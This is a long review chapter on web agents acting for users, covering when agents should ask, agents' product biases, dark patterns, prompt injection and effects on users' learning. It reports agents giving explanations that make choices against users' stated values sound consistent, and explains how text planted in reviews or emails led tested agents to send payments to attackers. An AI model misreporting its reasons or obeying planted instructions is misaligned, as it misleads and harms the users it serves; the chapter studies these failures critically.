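The formula needs a success probability for every step, which an agent may not have. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) tries to learn the timing from users instead. Its dataset, CowCorpus, contains 400 sessions in which 20 people did web tasks with CowPilot, the extension that lets users take over from the agent at any step. Each person did ten tasks chosen by the researchers and ten of their own. More than half of the self-chosen tasks were searches for information.

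On average, people took 1.6 of 8.7 steps on tasks set by the researchers and 0.9 of 7.0 on their own tasks. These averages imply about 3,140 steps in total, of which people took about 500, or 16%. The published totals are inconsistent with this, since 2,748 agent steps and 1,476 human steps would mean that people took 35%. This section uses the averages because they fit better with the data for the prediction test, where about one step in eight was an intervention.

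Guo and colleagues found three reasons people intervened. Some interventions corrected errors, such as when the agent clicked the wrong element or repeated the same action. Others expressed preferences, as when people asked for toothpaste without naming a brand and realized they cared about the brand only when they saw what the agent was doing. People also helped with things the agent handled badly, such as CAPTCHAs and drop-down menus, or took control to prevent a mistake they couldn't undo.

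The researchers then sorted participants by how often they stepped in, how many steps they took, when they took them and whether they handed control back:

| Style | What the user does |
|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely steps in |
| Takeover | Steps in seldom and late, then usually finishes the task |
| Hands-on | Steps in often, and regularly swaps control with the agent |
| Collaborative | Steps in selectively and earlier, then hands control back |

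These styles are a useful description, but the researchers set the sorting program to make four groups. The study had only 20 people, an average of five per group, so a larger study might group people differently.

### How well the predictions work

Before each step, a prediction model receives the task history, the current page and the agent's proposed action, and outputs either "ask" or "continue". Guo and colleagues trained two open models on CowCorpus and report that training raised their accuracy at predicting interventions by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points. Gemma, the larger model, rose from 23.9% to 85.3%, and LLaVA from 18.3% to 81.7%.

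Most of that gain reflects how badly the untrained models did. Untrained Gemma output "ask" at almost nine in ten steps. People let the agent continue at 85.3% of the steps, so a program that never asked would have matched the trained Gemma's accuracy.

Trained Gemma did better than such a program in one respect, catching 8 of the 37 interventions in the test with 8 false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no special training, caught 16 but raised about 59 false alarms. Guo and colleagues also scored the models on timing, giving credit for stopping at exactly the right step and penalizing stopping too soon. Trained Gemma scored 0.303 out of 1, barely ahead of Claude 4 Sonnet at 0.293. Newer models might do better, but these missed most of the times when people stepped in.

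Guo and colleagues built PlowPilot, a version of CowPilot that prompts the user only when the model predicts that the user will intervene. Sixteen people tried it, and their ratings averaged 36.8% higher than those for CowPilot across six questions, including whether users felt in control and whether the agent saved them time. The average rating for saving time rose from 4.05 to 5.25 out of 7.

The comparison was loose because only four of the original 20 participants came back, and the other 12 people in the new study had never used CowPilot. Guo and colleagues credit the whole improvement to the prediction model because both systems used the same underlying agent. But PlowPilot also freed people from watching every step, and they might have been nearly as pleased with an agent that asked just as rarely but at random moments, which the study didn't test.

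### Whether people step in when they should

Even a model that perfectly predicted when users step in would only reproduce their behavior, including their oversights. If people regularly overlook a sponsored result or a missing city tax, they don't step in, so the model learns that the agent should continue, and the agent fails to ask when the user most needs it to.

Guo and colleagues left hands-off users out of the prediction data because their sessions had no interventions to predict. A model that fitted these users perfectly would never ask them anything, even before a payment. Some may have been content with the agent's choices and others may not have been paying attention, but their sessions look the same in the data.

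People also interrupt agents when a question from the agent wouldn't help. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. An agent that predicted such an interruption and stopped to ask a question would make the delay worse. In another 32%, people supplied missing technical context or corrections, and a well-timed question might have prevented some of those interruptions.

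Records of interventions are better evidence of what bothers users and how often they will tolerate prompts. A system could use these records to adjust optional questions to each user's style, while keeping the compulsory checks for everyone.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, address the "should" more directly. On their rule, an agent should ask only if the answer is likely to improve its choice by more than the question costs the user. If *V* is the expected value of the agent's best choice, the value of a question is

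average of *V* after each possible answer − *V* now,

with each answer weighted by how likely it is.

Suppose the agent estimates a 70% chance that the traveller would prefer Hotel A and a 30% chance that they would prefer Hotel B, and that the wrong hotel would be €20 worse for them. Booking Hotel A without asking has an expected loss of €6, so a question that reveals the traveller's preference is worth €6, far more than the few seconds it takes to answer. If the chance that they preferred Hotel A were 99%, the question would be worth only 20 cents. It would also be worth little if the traveller hardly cared which hotel they got, however unsure the agent was.

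In tests that included choosing flights and shopping from vague requests, this rule did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Its weakness is that it relies on the language model's own estimates of what the user might want and how they would answer. If the model wrongly assigns a high probability to twenty-five minutes counting as "near", the rule will assign almost no value to asking.

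### Asking early without stopping

A question can also come too late to be useful. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of information from office and programming tasks and gave it to the agent at different points. In one set of tasks, agents that never learned a missing goal succeeded at least once in three attempts 40% of the time. This rose to 78% when they learned the goal a tenth of the way through, but only to 44% when they learned it halfway through. Information about which data to use kept some of its value until about halfway, but receiving it near the end left agents worse off than never receiving it.

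The models didn't ask early enough. Over 100 sessions per model, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, typically at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may ask sooner. A model trained on human interventions could also ask too late, since people often step in only after the agent has visibly gone wrong.

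Early questions work best when the user already knows the answer, as in these tasks, where the researchers had removed it from the request. The traveller can say at the start whether €450 includes the city tax. The agent should wait to ask about walking distance until it has a shortlist and the traveller has seen some prices.

Asking everything at the start would be tiring too. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) limited eight models to between one and three optional questions per task in simulated customer service and shopping. It counted each question as 1 to 3 units of attention, plus extra units if the question was hard to read or the agent could have found the answer itself. The limits cut the total units by 36 to 73%, and the agents kept 86 to 94% of the score they earned with unlimited questions. Confirmations that the service's own rules required didn't count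 towards the limit. This matters because an agent that has used up its questions on room preferences still has to ask before it pays.

An agent can sometimes ask a question without stopping work. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one busy person. An agent can send a question, carry on with work that doesn't depend on the answer, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask sooner, because the person can reply while the agent works. The best order for answering questions depends on everything that is waiting, so an agent can't tell from its own uncertainty alone whether its question should come first. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that took account of how each pair of tasks delayed each other cut costs by an average of 18 to 31% compared with three standard rules. The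 traveller's agent could send its question about the city tax when it starts the search, then collect prices until the answer arrives.

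## Does the agent choose what its user would choose?

A web agent can book a Lisbon hotel for the right dates and within budget but still pick one the traveller would have rejected. The request may have left out an important preference, the model may be biased towards certain options, or the site's owner may have designed the page to steer visitors. A fuller request can supply the missing preference, but it does little to correct a model's bias towards whatever is at the top of the page.

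### What the request leaves out

In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 14 everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or renting a car, on imitation websites. Some requests included a general value, such as frugality, or a specific preference, such as vegan food. When a request included neither, the agents took the shortest route to a result and leaned towards frugality and conformity. That suits a traveller who wants the cheapest acceptable room but not one who would happily pay €45 more to stay on the main square, and the agent can't tell from such a request which traveller it is booking for.

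Stating a value or preference led the agents to use the matching filters and mostly choose accordingly. But discounts and advertisements on the page often led them to choose against the user's stated values, and they then gave reasons that made the choice sound consistent with those values. A user who read only the reasons in the trace would have little reason to suspect the mismatch.

An agent can also read a priority into a request that states none. In *CAVEAT*, a shopping-agent test from Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for products with two qualities, such as a laptop that was light and had a long battery life. They then swapped only the order of the two qualities. The agent usually bought the product that was best, among those it had looked at, on whichever quality came first. It did so in 45 of 50 runs with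 one order and 41 of 50 with the other. In its explanations, it claimed that the user wanted to prioritize the first quality. So "a cheap, central hotel" and "a central, cheap hotel" might lead to different bookings.

Users can prevent some of this by saying which quality matters more, though not when a preference forms only once they see the options.

### What the model favours

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop to measure the models' own preferences. The shop showed eight products in two rows of four, and the agents had to buy something that would suit a typical person. Across thousands of trials, the researchers shuffled the products' positions and randomly varied their prices, ratings, review counts and labels, so that they could separate the effect of position from the effect of the product itself.

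They analysed the choices with a conditional logit model. It gives each product *j* a score *U*, which is the sum of the effects of its features, and turns the scores into probabilities:

*P*(*j*) = exp(*U*ⱼ) / Σ exp(*U*ₖ), summed over all eight products *k*.

A feature that adds *β* to a product's score multiplies the odds that the agent chooses it by exp(*β*). For GPT-4.1, a "Sponsored" label had a *β* of −0.248, which multiplies the odds by 0.78. The label would lower a product's chance of being chosen from 10% (odds of 0.111) to 8.0% (odds of 0.087). The table applies the same calculation to the other models and to the shop's "Overall Pick" label.

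| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured columns (all three favoured the top row) | Middle two | First | Third and fourth |
| A 10% product with a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| A 10% product with an "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to buy it. Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced the effect, which persisted when they received a plain list of product data instead of a page. After one update, Gemini switched from preferring the bottom row to preferring the top.

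The request was vague, so most of these choices can't be called wrong, but being in the second column doesn't give a shopper a reason to want a stapler. The researchers also tested cases with a clearly better option, where one product was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones. GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper product about 9% of the time.

The timing of an offer can matter as much as its position. In *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft simulation (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), agents for customers exchanged messages with agents for restaurants and building contractors, then accepted an offer. The customers' agents took the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and hardly ever took the third. A hotel could therefore win such an agent's booking by answering first, even if another hotel had a better room.

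Bansal and colleagues scored each purchase as

value to the customer × fit − price,

where fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. When the agents received the three best-matching businesses, some models came close to the highest possible total. With ordinary search, more results made things worse. Going from three results to a hundred lowered the total by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could choose from. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and all these models are at least a year old, so current agents may search better.

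### Six agents and sixteen dark patterns

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* is the fullest comparison of agents, people and supervised agents on manipulative pages. The researchers built 16 imitation shopping, social media and video sites, each with one dark pattern. They tested two commercial agents, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use, and four general models that worked through Browser Use. Every agent was allowed to stop, whether or not it was stuck.

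| Agent | Avoided the pattern | Stopped to ask the user | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Computer Use | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10 | 0 | 6 |

GPT-4o, the sixth agent, also failed on several patterns, including preselected boxes and trick questions. The commercial agents did better mainly because they asked the user before steps such as accepting terms of service, so the outcome depended on the user's answer.

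All six agents avoided false urgency, claims of scarcity and popularity, and wording meant to shame the user into agreeing. Most recognised only three or four of the 16 patterns, though, and none recognised more than six. They often avoided a trap by accident. For example, GPT-4o got past emotionally manipulative wording by choosing the first reasonably priced item, and never mentioned the wording in its reasoning.

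Agents didn't reliably protect the user when they noticed a problem, either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 both noticed a preselected box that agreed to share the user's information, and left it ticked because the form required no further action. Claude also noticed a duplicate item in its shopping cart and checked out anyway. The researchers attribute this to agents putting the assigned goal first. Unticking a box or emptying a cart takes extra steps that don't advance the purchase. The explanation fits what the agents did, but it relies on their written reasoning, which may not reflect the real cause of an action. Operator gave its reasons only afterwards, when the researchers asked.

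### People watching Operator

In the second part of the study, 22 people did eight of the tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight. They didn't know that the study was about dark patterns. To avoid long waits, supervisors watched recordings of Operator at work. Letting the video play counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as refusal. These are some of the shares who avoided each pattern:

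| Dark pattern | Working alone | Supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Preselected settings ("bad defaults") | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Trick questions | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced disclosure of information | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Relevant information made to look unimportant | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| False claims about what other people chose | 100.0% | 90.9% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

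The paper reports that 14 of the 16 patterns improved under supervision, but its table shows that 10 improved, four stayed level at 100%, and two got worse. Each percentage comes from only about 10 to 12 people. The fall for registration, probably from four people in ten to three in twelve, may be chance. The gain for preselected settings, probably from four in twelve to eight in ten, is less likely to be.

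Supervisors did better partly because they were cautious. Many ended a task when Operator did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. They avoided the dark pattern without having to recognise it, but left the task unfinished. This caution helps less when a dark pattern looks normal. Participants thought it was normal for a site to require an account, so most presumably saw no reason to object when Operator reached the registration page.

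Supervisors also saw less of the page. They reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. The researchers call this attentional tunnelling. Four people said they had looked only at the item Operator selected, and two had inspected only the tab it opened. One said of the other products, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted Operator's choice of bin bags, but later returned to the site and decided they might be too small. A third wanted the agent to show its top three choices and let the user decide.

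### Newer agents on manipulative pages

The agents in that study date from early 2025. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents, including Browser Use, with models of about the same age on imitation shopping, news, streaming and health sites. When a site had one dark pattern, it worked on the agents 41% of the time. Some patterns that failed alone worked when combined with others. Even step-by-step instructions for avoiding a particular pattern reduced the agents' susceptibility by only about 32% on average.

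*Before Acting, Change the State* (Yang, Cheng and Xie, September 2026) used the same sites to test an agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. The agent fell for single patterns 29.5% of the time and for combinations 54.4% of the time. The agents and the mix of tasks differed from those in the earlier test, so the drop from 41% to 29.5% is only a rough sign of progress.

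Yang and colleagues also built a defence, Veer, for cases where the right action has a bad result. If a user asks for a bottle and the shop adds a warranty to the cart, clicking "checkout" is still the right next step, but it now buys the warranty too. Before each action, Veer predicts the result and compares it with the original request. If the result includes something the user didn't authorise, Veer plans how to remove it, does so one step at a time while checking the page, and hands control back to the agent. With Veer, single patterns worked on the agent 4.5% of the time and combinations 14.7%, and the agent completed slightly more tasks than before. In a separate set of shopping tests, Veer cut the rate from 37.5% to 0.3%, but task completion fell from 47.6% to 41.0%, partly because some of those tasks had no specified safe way to finish.

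Better models may not solve the problem unaided. In *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025), the success rate of dark patterns rose from 38.5% against the smallest of four Qwen models to 73.7% against the largest. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason for longer also raised the rate. In one case, Gemini dismissed a pop-up for an air fryer as marketing when it reasoned little, but when it reasoned more, it closed the pop-up, later took it as a clue that the air fryer was worthwhile, and bought it. The comparison of model sizes may overstate the effect, because the smallest Qwen model completed only 11.7% of its tasks and may often have failed before a dark pattern could affect it.

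### Shops that favour some products

A shop can steer an agent without hiding or falsifying anything. Li and colleagues built nine imitation marketplaces, including one for short-term lodging, and gave each shopping task exactly one best product. Each marketplace had a neutral version and a steered one. The steered version promoted other products, chosen at random, through sponsored slots, favourable ranking, discounts, preselected extras and late fees. Prices and product details were the same in both versions, and an agent could find every relevant fact before it paid. The cost of steering is therefore the difference in how often agents bought the best product. Across five model families, this was

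78.6% (neutral) − 17.3% (steered) = 61.3 percentage points.

GPT-5.6 Sol did best, but even its rate fell from 91.0% to 53.8% when it used little reasoning. On the general shopping site, it always bought the best product in the neutral version, but sponsored placement alone reduced its rate to 63.3% and late fees alone reduced it to 83.3%. The €4 nightly city tax in the Lisbon example is one such late fee.

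Allouah and colleagues found that agents penalize sponsored products, but they measured the effect of the label with position held constant. A sponsored slot also brings a better position, so their finding need not conflict with the result for sponsored placement. When Li and colleagues moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top, the agent looked at it in all 60 runs, up from 45, and bought it in 48, up from 0.

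More reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate on steered pages of the general shopping site from 51.7% to 90.0%, but it didn't help when the shop was much larger. With 2,112 products on 88 pages of results, Sol found the best product in 90% of neutral runs but in none of 50 steered runs. In every failure, it bought an acceptable product from the first page.

The researchers then had the agent write down the user's requirements before browsing and keep them fixed. They also gave it a tool to check, before buying anything, whether it had searched far enough and whether a missing fact could change the choice. This raised Sol's rate in the large shop from 0% to 80%. Putting the same advice in the instructions raised it to only 13.3%. In the smaller shop, a weaker model took 2.6 times as long with the new method, which matters little if the user isn't waiting.

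These figures come from a stress test and don't estimate how often agents fail in real shops. The main comparison used eight kinds of steering at once, and every task had a single right answer. A request for a hotel "near the centre" has no single right answer, which makes a poor choice harder to detect.

### Prompt injection

Dark patterns work on anyone who uses the page and usually benefit the site owner, while prompt injection targets the agent through instructions placed in text it will read. Those instructions can come from anyone able to add such text, such as a reviewer, an advertiser or the sender of an email. A person would ignore an instruction in the middle of a hotel review, but a language model can mistake it for part of the user's request because it receives both as text.

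This weakens the case for unattended browsing because a mistaken agent may do much more harm than buying the wrong product. It often has access to the user's accounts, so it could send private information or money to a stranger with nobody watching. Rare failures also add up over many attempts, as errors do over the steps of a long task.

Models differ widely in how well they resist planted text. In 2025 tests by Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost completely, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave in only to the stronger attempts in one of the two markets. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to the business that had planted the text. Newer models may well resist better, but companies don't rely on the model alone. Google's gatekeeper for new sites and Anthropic's reviewer for Claude Code never receive page contents, and Anthropic still calls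 its Chrome extension risky.

Ersoy and colleagues note that researchers had documented few such attacks outside the laboratory, whereas dark patterns are widespread. In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission and its international partners found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76% of the sites and apps they examined. Dark patterns are therefore the more likely problem for most errands, although a successful injection could do more harm.

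### People choose badly too

Supporters of delegation can answer that the traveller might have done no better alone. In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) added realistic dark patterns to 55 live websites and gave shopping and booking tasks to 29 people and five agents. The people avoided 67.5% of the patterns. The best agent, Browser Use with GPT-5, avoided 68.3%, and the others avoided between 62.4% and 66.0%. The researchers found no detectable overall difference between people and agents. Both were poor at noticing hidden information and preselected options.

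The comparison may overstate how well people in general resist manipulation, because the participants were aged 18 to 37, well educated, and shopped online at least once a week. Earlier research that Guo and colleagues cite found older and less educated consumers easier to manipulate. An agent that only matches these participants could therefore protect many other users better than they protect themselves.

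In *DECEPTICON*, however, dark patterns worked on people 31% of the time, compared with 59.6% to 78.5% for agents. Cuvin and colleagues had used an agent's attempts to make their generated pages harder, which could have put agents at a disadvantage. That can't fully explain the gap, because agents also did worse than people on copies of real pages. The details of a design seem to matter a great deal. False signs of popularity worked on the agents in *DECEPTICON* at least 60% of the time, but the agents in *SusBench* avoided them more than 90% of the time. Neither study settles whether agents are generally easier to manipulate than people.

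The assistant can persuade people, as the shop can. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 participants. People selected randomly chosen sponsored e-books much more often when an AI actively promoted them in conversation than when they appeared in ordinary search results. The researchers also offered people a dollar in place of their book, and found no significant sign that the promotion had left them with books they valued less. This is a crude measure, but it suggests that sponsored choices aren't always bad ones.

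Supporters also argue that an agent can compare far more options than a person would. The neutral version of the large shop supports this, since few people would find the best of 2,112 products. But being able to compare hundreds of hotels is of little use unless something makes the agent keep looking. Once the shop steered its visitors, the same agent never left the first page of results, and it needed the extra checks to recover most of its advantage.

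An agent's mistakes can also affect more people than one shopper's, because a habit such as clicking the top result is shared by everyone who uses the same model. Allouah and colleagues found that agents never bought some of the brands on offer, and that different models favoured different products. Sellers can exploit these preferences. When a second AI rewrote one product's description to appeal to a particular shopping agent, without inventing any features, the product's share of purchases rose significantly in a quarter of the tests. The largest rise was 23.6 percentage points, for a phone cover.

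## What happens to users' own judgement

When an agent finds the sources, reads them and recommends Hotel A, the traveller saves an evening but learns little about hotels in Lisbon, and may know too little to judge the recommendation. If they delegate every trip, they may also become worse at finding and weighing information, or never learn to do it. Evidence about one task doesn't show such a lasting loss, because someone who skips the reviews once can still read them next time. Researchers know much more about single tasks than about lasting effects, and they have mostly studied chatbots, search summaries and coding assistants rather than web agents.

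### Sources that few people open

AI answers often link to their sources, but people rarely follow the links. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed a month of browsing by 900 US adults. Of their 68,879 Google searches, 12,593 produced an AI summary above the ordinary results. People clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to these pages and an ordinary result in 8%, compared with 15% for ordinary results on pages without a summary. They were also more likely to end their browsing session after seeing a page with a summary (26% against 16%).

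These figures don't prove that summaries discourage clicking, because Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of search. For example, 60% of searches that began with words like "who" or "why" produced a summary. Many such questions have short answers, so people might have clicked less even without one.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, addressed this problem with an experiment. They recruited 1,065 people to use a Chrome extension for two weeks and randomly assigned them to groups. For one group, the extension hid the AI summaries and moved the other results up so that nothing looked missing. On searches that would normally trigger a summary, this group clicked 0.61 ordinary results per search, while people who saw Google's usual page clicked 0.38, or 38% fewer. The groups behaved alike on searches that triggered no summary, which is good evidence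 that the summaries caused the drop. In a later version of the analysis, the drop was 39.8%. Agarwal and Sen also report that links inside the summaries supplied only about 8% of all clicks.

In a survey afterwards, people who had lost the summaries found searching as easy as the others did and rated the results about as highly, so the summaries brought no convenience that users noticed. People who opened fewer pages didn't feel worse informed either, but it is hard to know what you have missed on pages you didn't open.

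A third group's searches all went to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, which made this condition the most like using an agent. Many of these participants dropped out, and some installed other extensions to get around the redirection. Those who stayed visited publishers' sites much less than people with ordinary Google, but they may have been the ones who liked AI answers most, so Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory.

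People who open fewer sources for one question don't necessarily explore less overall. In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) studied browsing records and found that use of language models was associated with more individual exploration of the web. Curious people may do more of both, or a quick answer to one question may leave time for another. A web agent could also lead to more exploration if its user reads more in the time it saves.

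Clicks measure effort, but opening a page doesn't guarantee good judgement. Someone who wants to know when a museum closes loses nothing by trusting a correct summary. Not opening the sources becomes a problem when the summary is wrong or misrepresents them.

### Answers that misreport their sources

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes a test by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions in 14 languages and assessed the answers. According to the full report by the EBU and the BBC, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. The most common problems, found in 31% of answers, involved sources, such as attributing a false claim to a broadcaster that never made it.

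Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while each of the other three products had them in less than 25%. If all four gave the same number of answers, Gemini accounted for more than half of these problems, so the overall figure does not describe any one product well.

On questions about BBC news, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier BBC test, published in February 2025, to 37% in this one, ASIS International reports. The assistants tested are now more than a year old, and current ones may well do better. The journalists assessed answers rather than readers, so the test doesn't measure how many people the errors misled. But if people open cited pages as rarely as Pew found, most readers would have no chance to notice a misattribution. A citation can even make an unchecked claim more convincing, much as the green ticks in Microsoft's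 redesigned trace seemed to.

A web agent that opens pages for itself can still consult the wrong ones. In *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues at Stanford University and Together AI, a cloud company, tested six models with web-search tools. The models were weakest at finding the relevant news reports. A user who followed the links in a model's answer wouldn't discover the reports it had missed.

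The range of views may also narrow before the answer reaches the user. *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2025) compared what 27 models wrote about 155 topics with what a basic web search returned. Nearly all the models produced a less varied set of claims than the search did. Newer models produced more varied claims, but larger models produced less varied ones. Giving models retrieved documents increased the variety, though by different amounts in different cultural contexts. That is somewhat encouraging for web agents, which read pages as they work. The study didn't test what people make of the material they receive.

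### What people learn from a summary

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with a total of 10,462 participants. Participants typically researched a practical topic, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, using either an AI summary or ordinary web links, and then wrote advice for a friend.

*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which all 1,979 participants received the same prepared information, so a difference in the facts supplied by the chatbot and the search engine could not explain a difference in the advice. Each participant typed a single query and saw the information either as a series of linked websites or as one ChatGPT-style summary. A further experiment kept the search engine the same and compared Google's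 ordinary results with its AI summaries.

infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that people who learned from AI summaries spent less time on the topic and said they learned fewer new things. They also put less thought into their advice, which was shorter and more like everyone else's. In a separate test, 1,501 people rated the advice without knowing how the writers had done their research. They found advice based on AI summaries less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

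Adding links to the summaries did not remove the difference. About 800 people took part in an experiment with a version of ChatGPT that linked to its sources, and only around one in four opened any of the links, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*. That is far more than Pew's 1%, but these people were researching a whole topic, not doing a single search.

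The experiments measured effort, opinion and the quality of a written text. They are weaker evidence about recall, and they didn't test whether people would make a worse choice for themselves. With more than 10,000 participants, researchers can detect quite small differences, so consistent results don't mean that the loss was large. Participants earned the same payment however good their advice was, so they had little reason to read beyond a convenient summary, whereas people planning their own holiday might do so.

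Some of the loss may come from spending less time. A person who read the summary and then spent the time saved on follow-up questions might have learned as much as the web searchers. Melumad and Yun's explanation is that searchers gain deeper knowledge because they have to find the information and fit it together themselves.

People can overestimate or underestimate how much they have learned. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes an earlier experiment in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more mental engagement but did worse on a test than students who used traditional methods. Users of a web agent may likewise feel better informed than they are.

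The problem should be greater with a web agent in one respect, because full delegation may present only one option, whereas a summary about Lisbon hotels at least shows several. Even people who supervise an agent can miss the alternatives, as some of Operator's supervisors did. The closest evidence from an agent is that users of Pista, the spreadsheet agent, could explain more of its work than people who saw only the finished changes.

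A traveller who uses an agent to find a hotel room in Lisbon may not care about becoming an expert on the city, but their lack of knowledge matters when they have to judge the agent's recommendation. If they have read only "Hotel A is the best match", they can do little more than repeat it, whereas comparing the hotels themselves would have let them explain to a companion why they passed over the one on the main square.

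### Learning a skill with an assistant

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with it. All had instructions and web search, and half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Both groups then took a quiz without AI.

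The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points, although the paper gives 17%. The difference is 0.74 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*, which is Hedges' *g* without the small-sample correction). Unlike Melumad and Yun's measures, the quiz tested knowledge directly, with questions on concepts, reading code and finding errors.

The gap was largest for finding errors. Programmers without the assistant ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those who had it. Shen and Tamkin think working out the causes of these errors taught the programmers without the assistant how Trio behaves. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time on average, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to it, a total of 11 minutes in one case.

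How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
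| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people who asked for explanations or asked about concepts averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. The four who had the assistant write everything finished about three and a half minutes faster than the group without AI but learned much less.

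Participants chose their own way of working, so these differences don't establish that asking questions protects learning. Those who asked how Trio worked may have been more interested in it to begin with. Each row also covers only two to seven people, so one unusual programmer could change an average considerably. Only the comparison between the two randomly assigned groups shows cause and effect.

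More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the research, describes them as mostly junior. People with the assistant scored lower on average at every level of experience, so the effect doesn't seem limited to beginners. The trial studied people learning something new and didn't test whether an existing skill fades.

Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, because writing a question makes a person think about the task, and an agent needs fewer questions. This is plausible for web agents too, but most adults have compared prices and read reviews for years before they first use one, whereas nobody in the trial knew Trio. A closer parallel to the trial is someone who has never chosen a health insurance policy and has an agent choose the first one. That person may not learn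 which exclusions to look for next year.

### Effects that last

The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes two kinds of lasting loss. Deskilling happens when an expert stops practising and gets worse, as Bainbridge feared for plant operators. Never-skilling happens when a beginner relies on the tool from the start and never becomes good. The Trio result is a warning about never-skilling, but participants took the quiz straight after an hour's work, so it can't show how they would perform months later.

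Evidence about longer use comes mostly from self-reports. Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed knowledge workers for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*. The workers reported putting in less mental effort when they used generative AI, as Shen and Tamkin note in their review of earlier research. The survey measured perceived effort, so it can't establish that the workers' judgement got worse. They may have stopped thinking about the work, or the AI may have taken over the dull parts. The survey was also observational, so the people who relied on AI most may already have differed from the others.

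A more recent survey suggests one way a decline could begin. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software* (2026), programmers reported now asking AI for information they would once have looked up in documentation, and the paper suggests that reading code is becoming less relevant too. People may well lose skills they no longer practise, but the survey recorded changes in the programmers' work, not in their ability.

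Shen and Tamkin also cite two studies in which people did better work with AI but lost the advantage when they had to work without it. In one, people did writing tasks such as emails and performance reviews. In the other, consultants analysed data, and the researchers compared AI to an "exoskeleton". These findings show that people may not learn a skill when AI helps them, which is different from losing a skill they already have.

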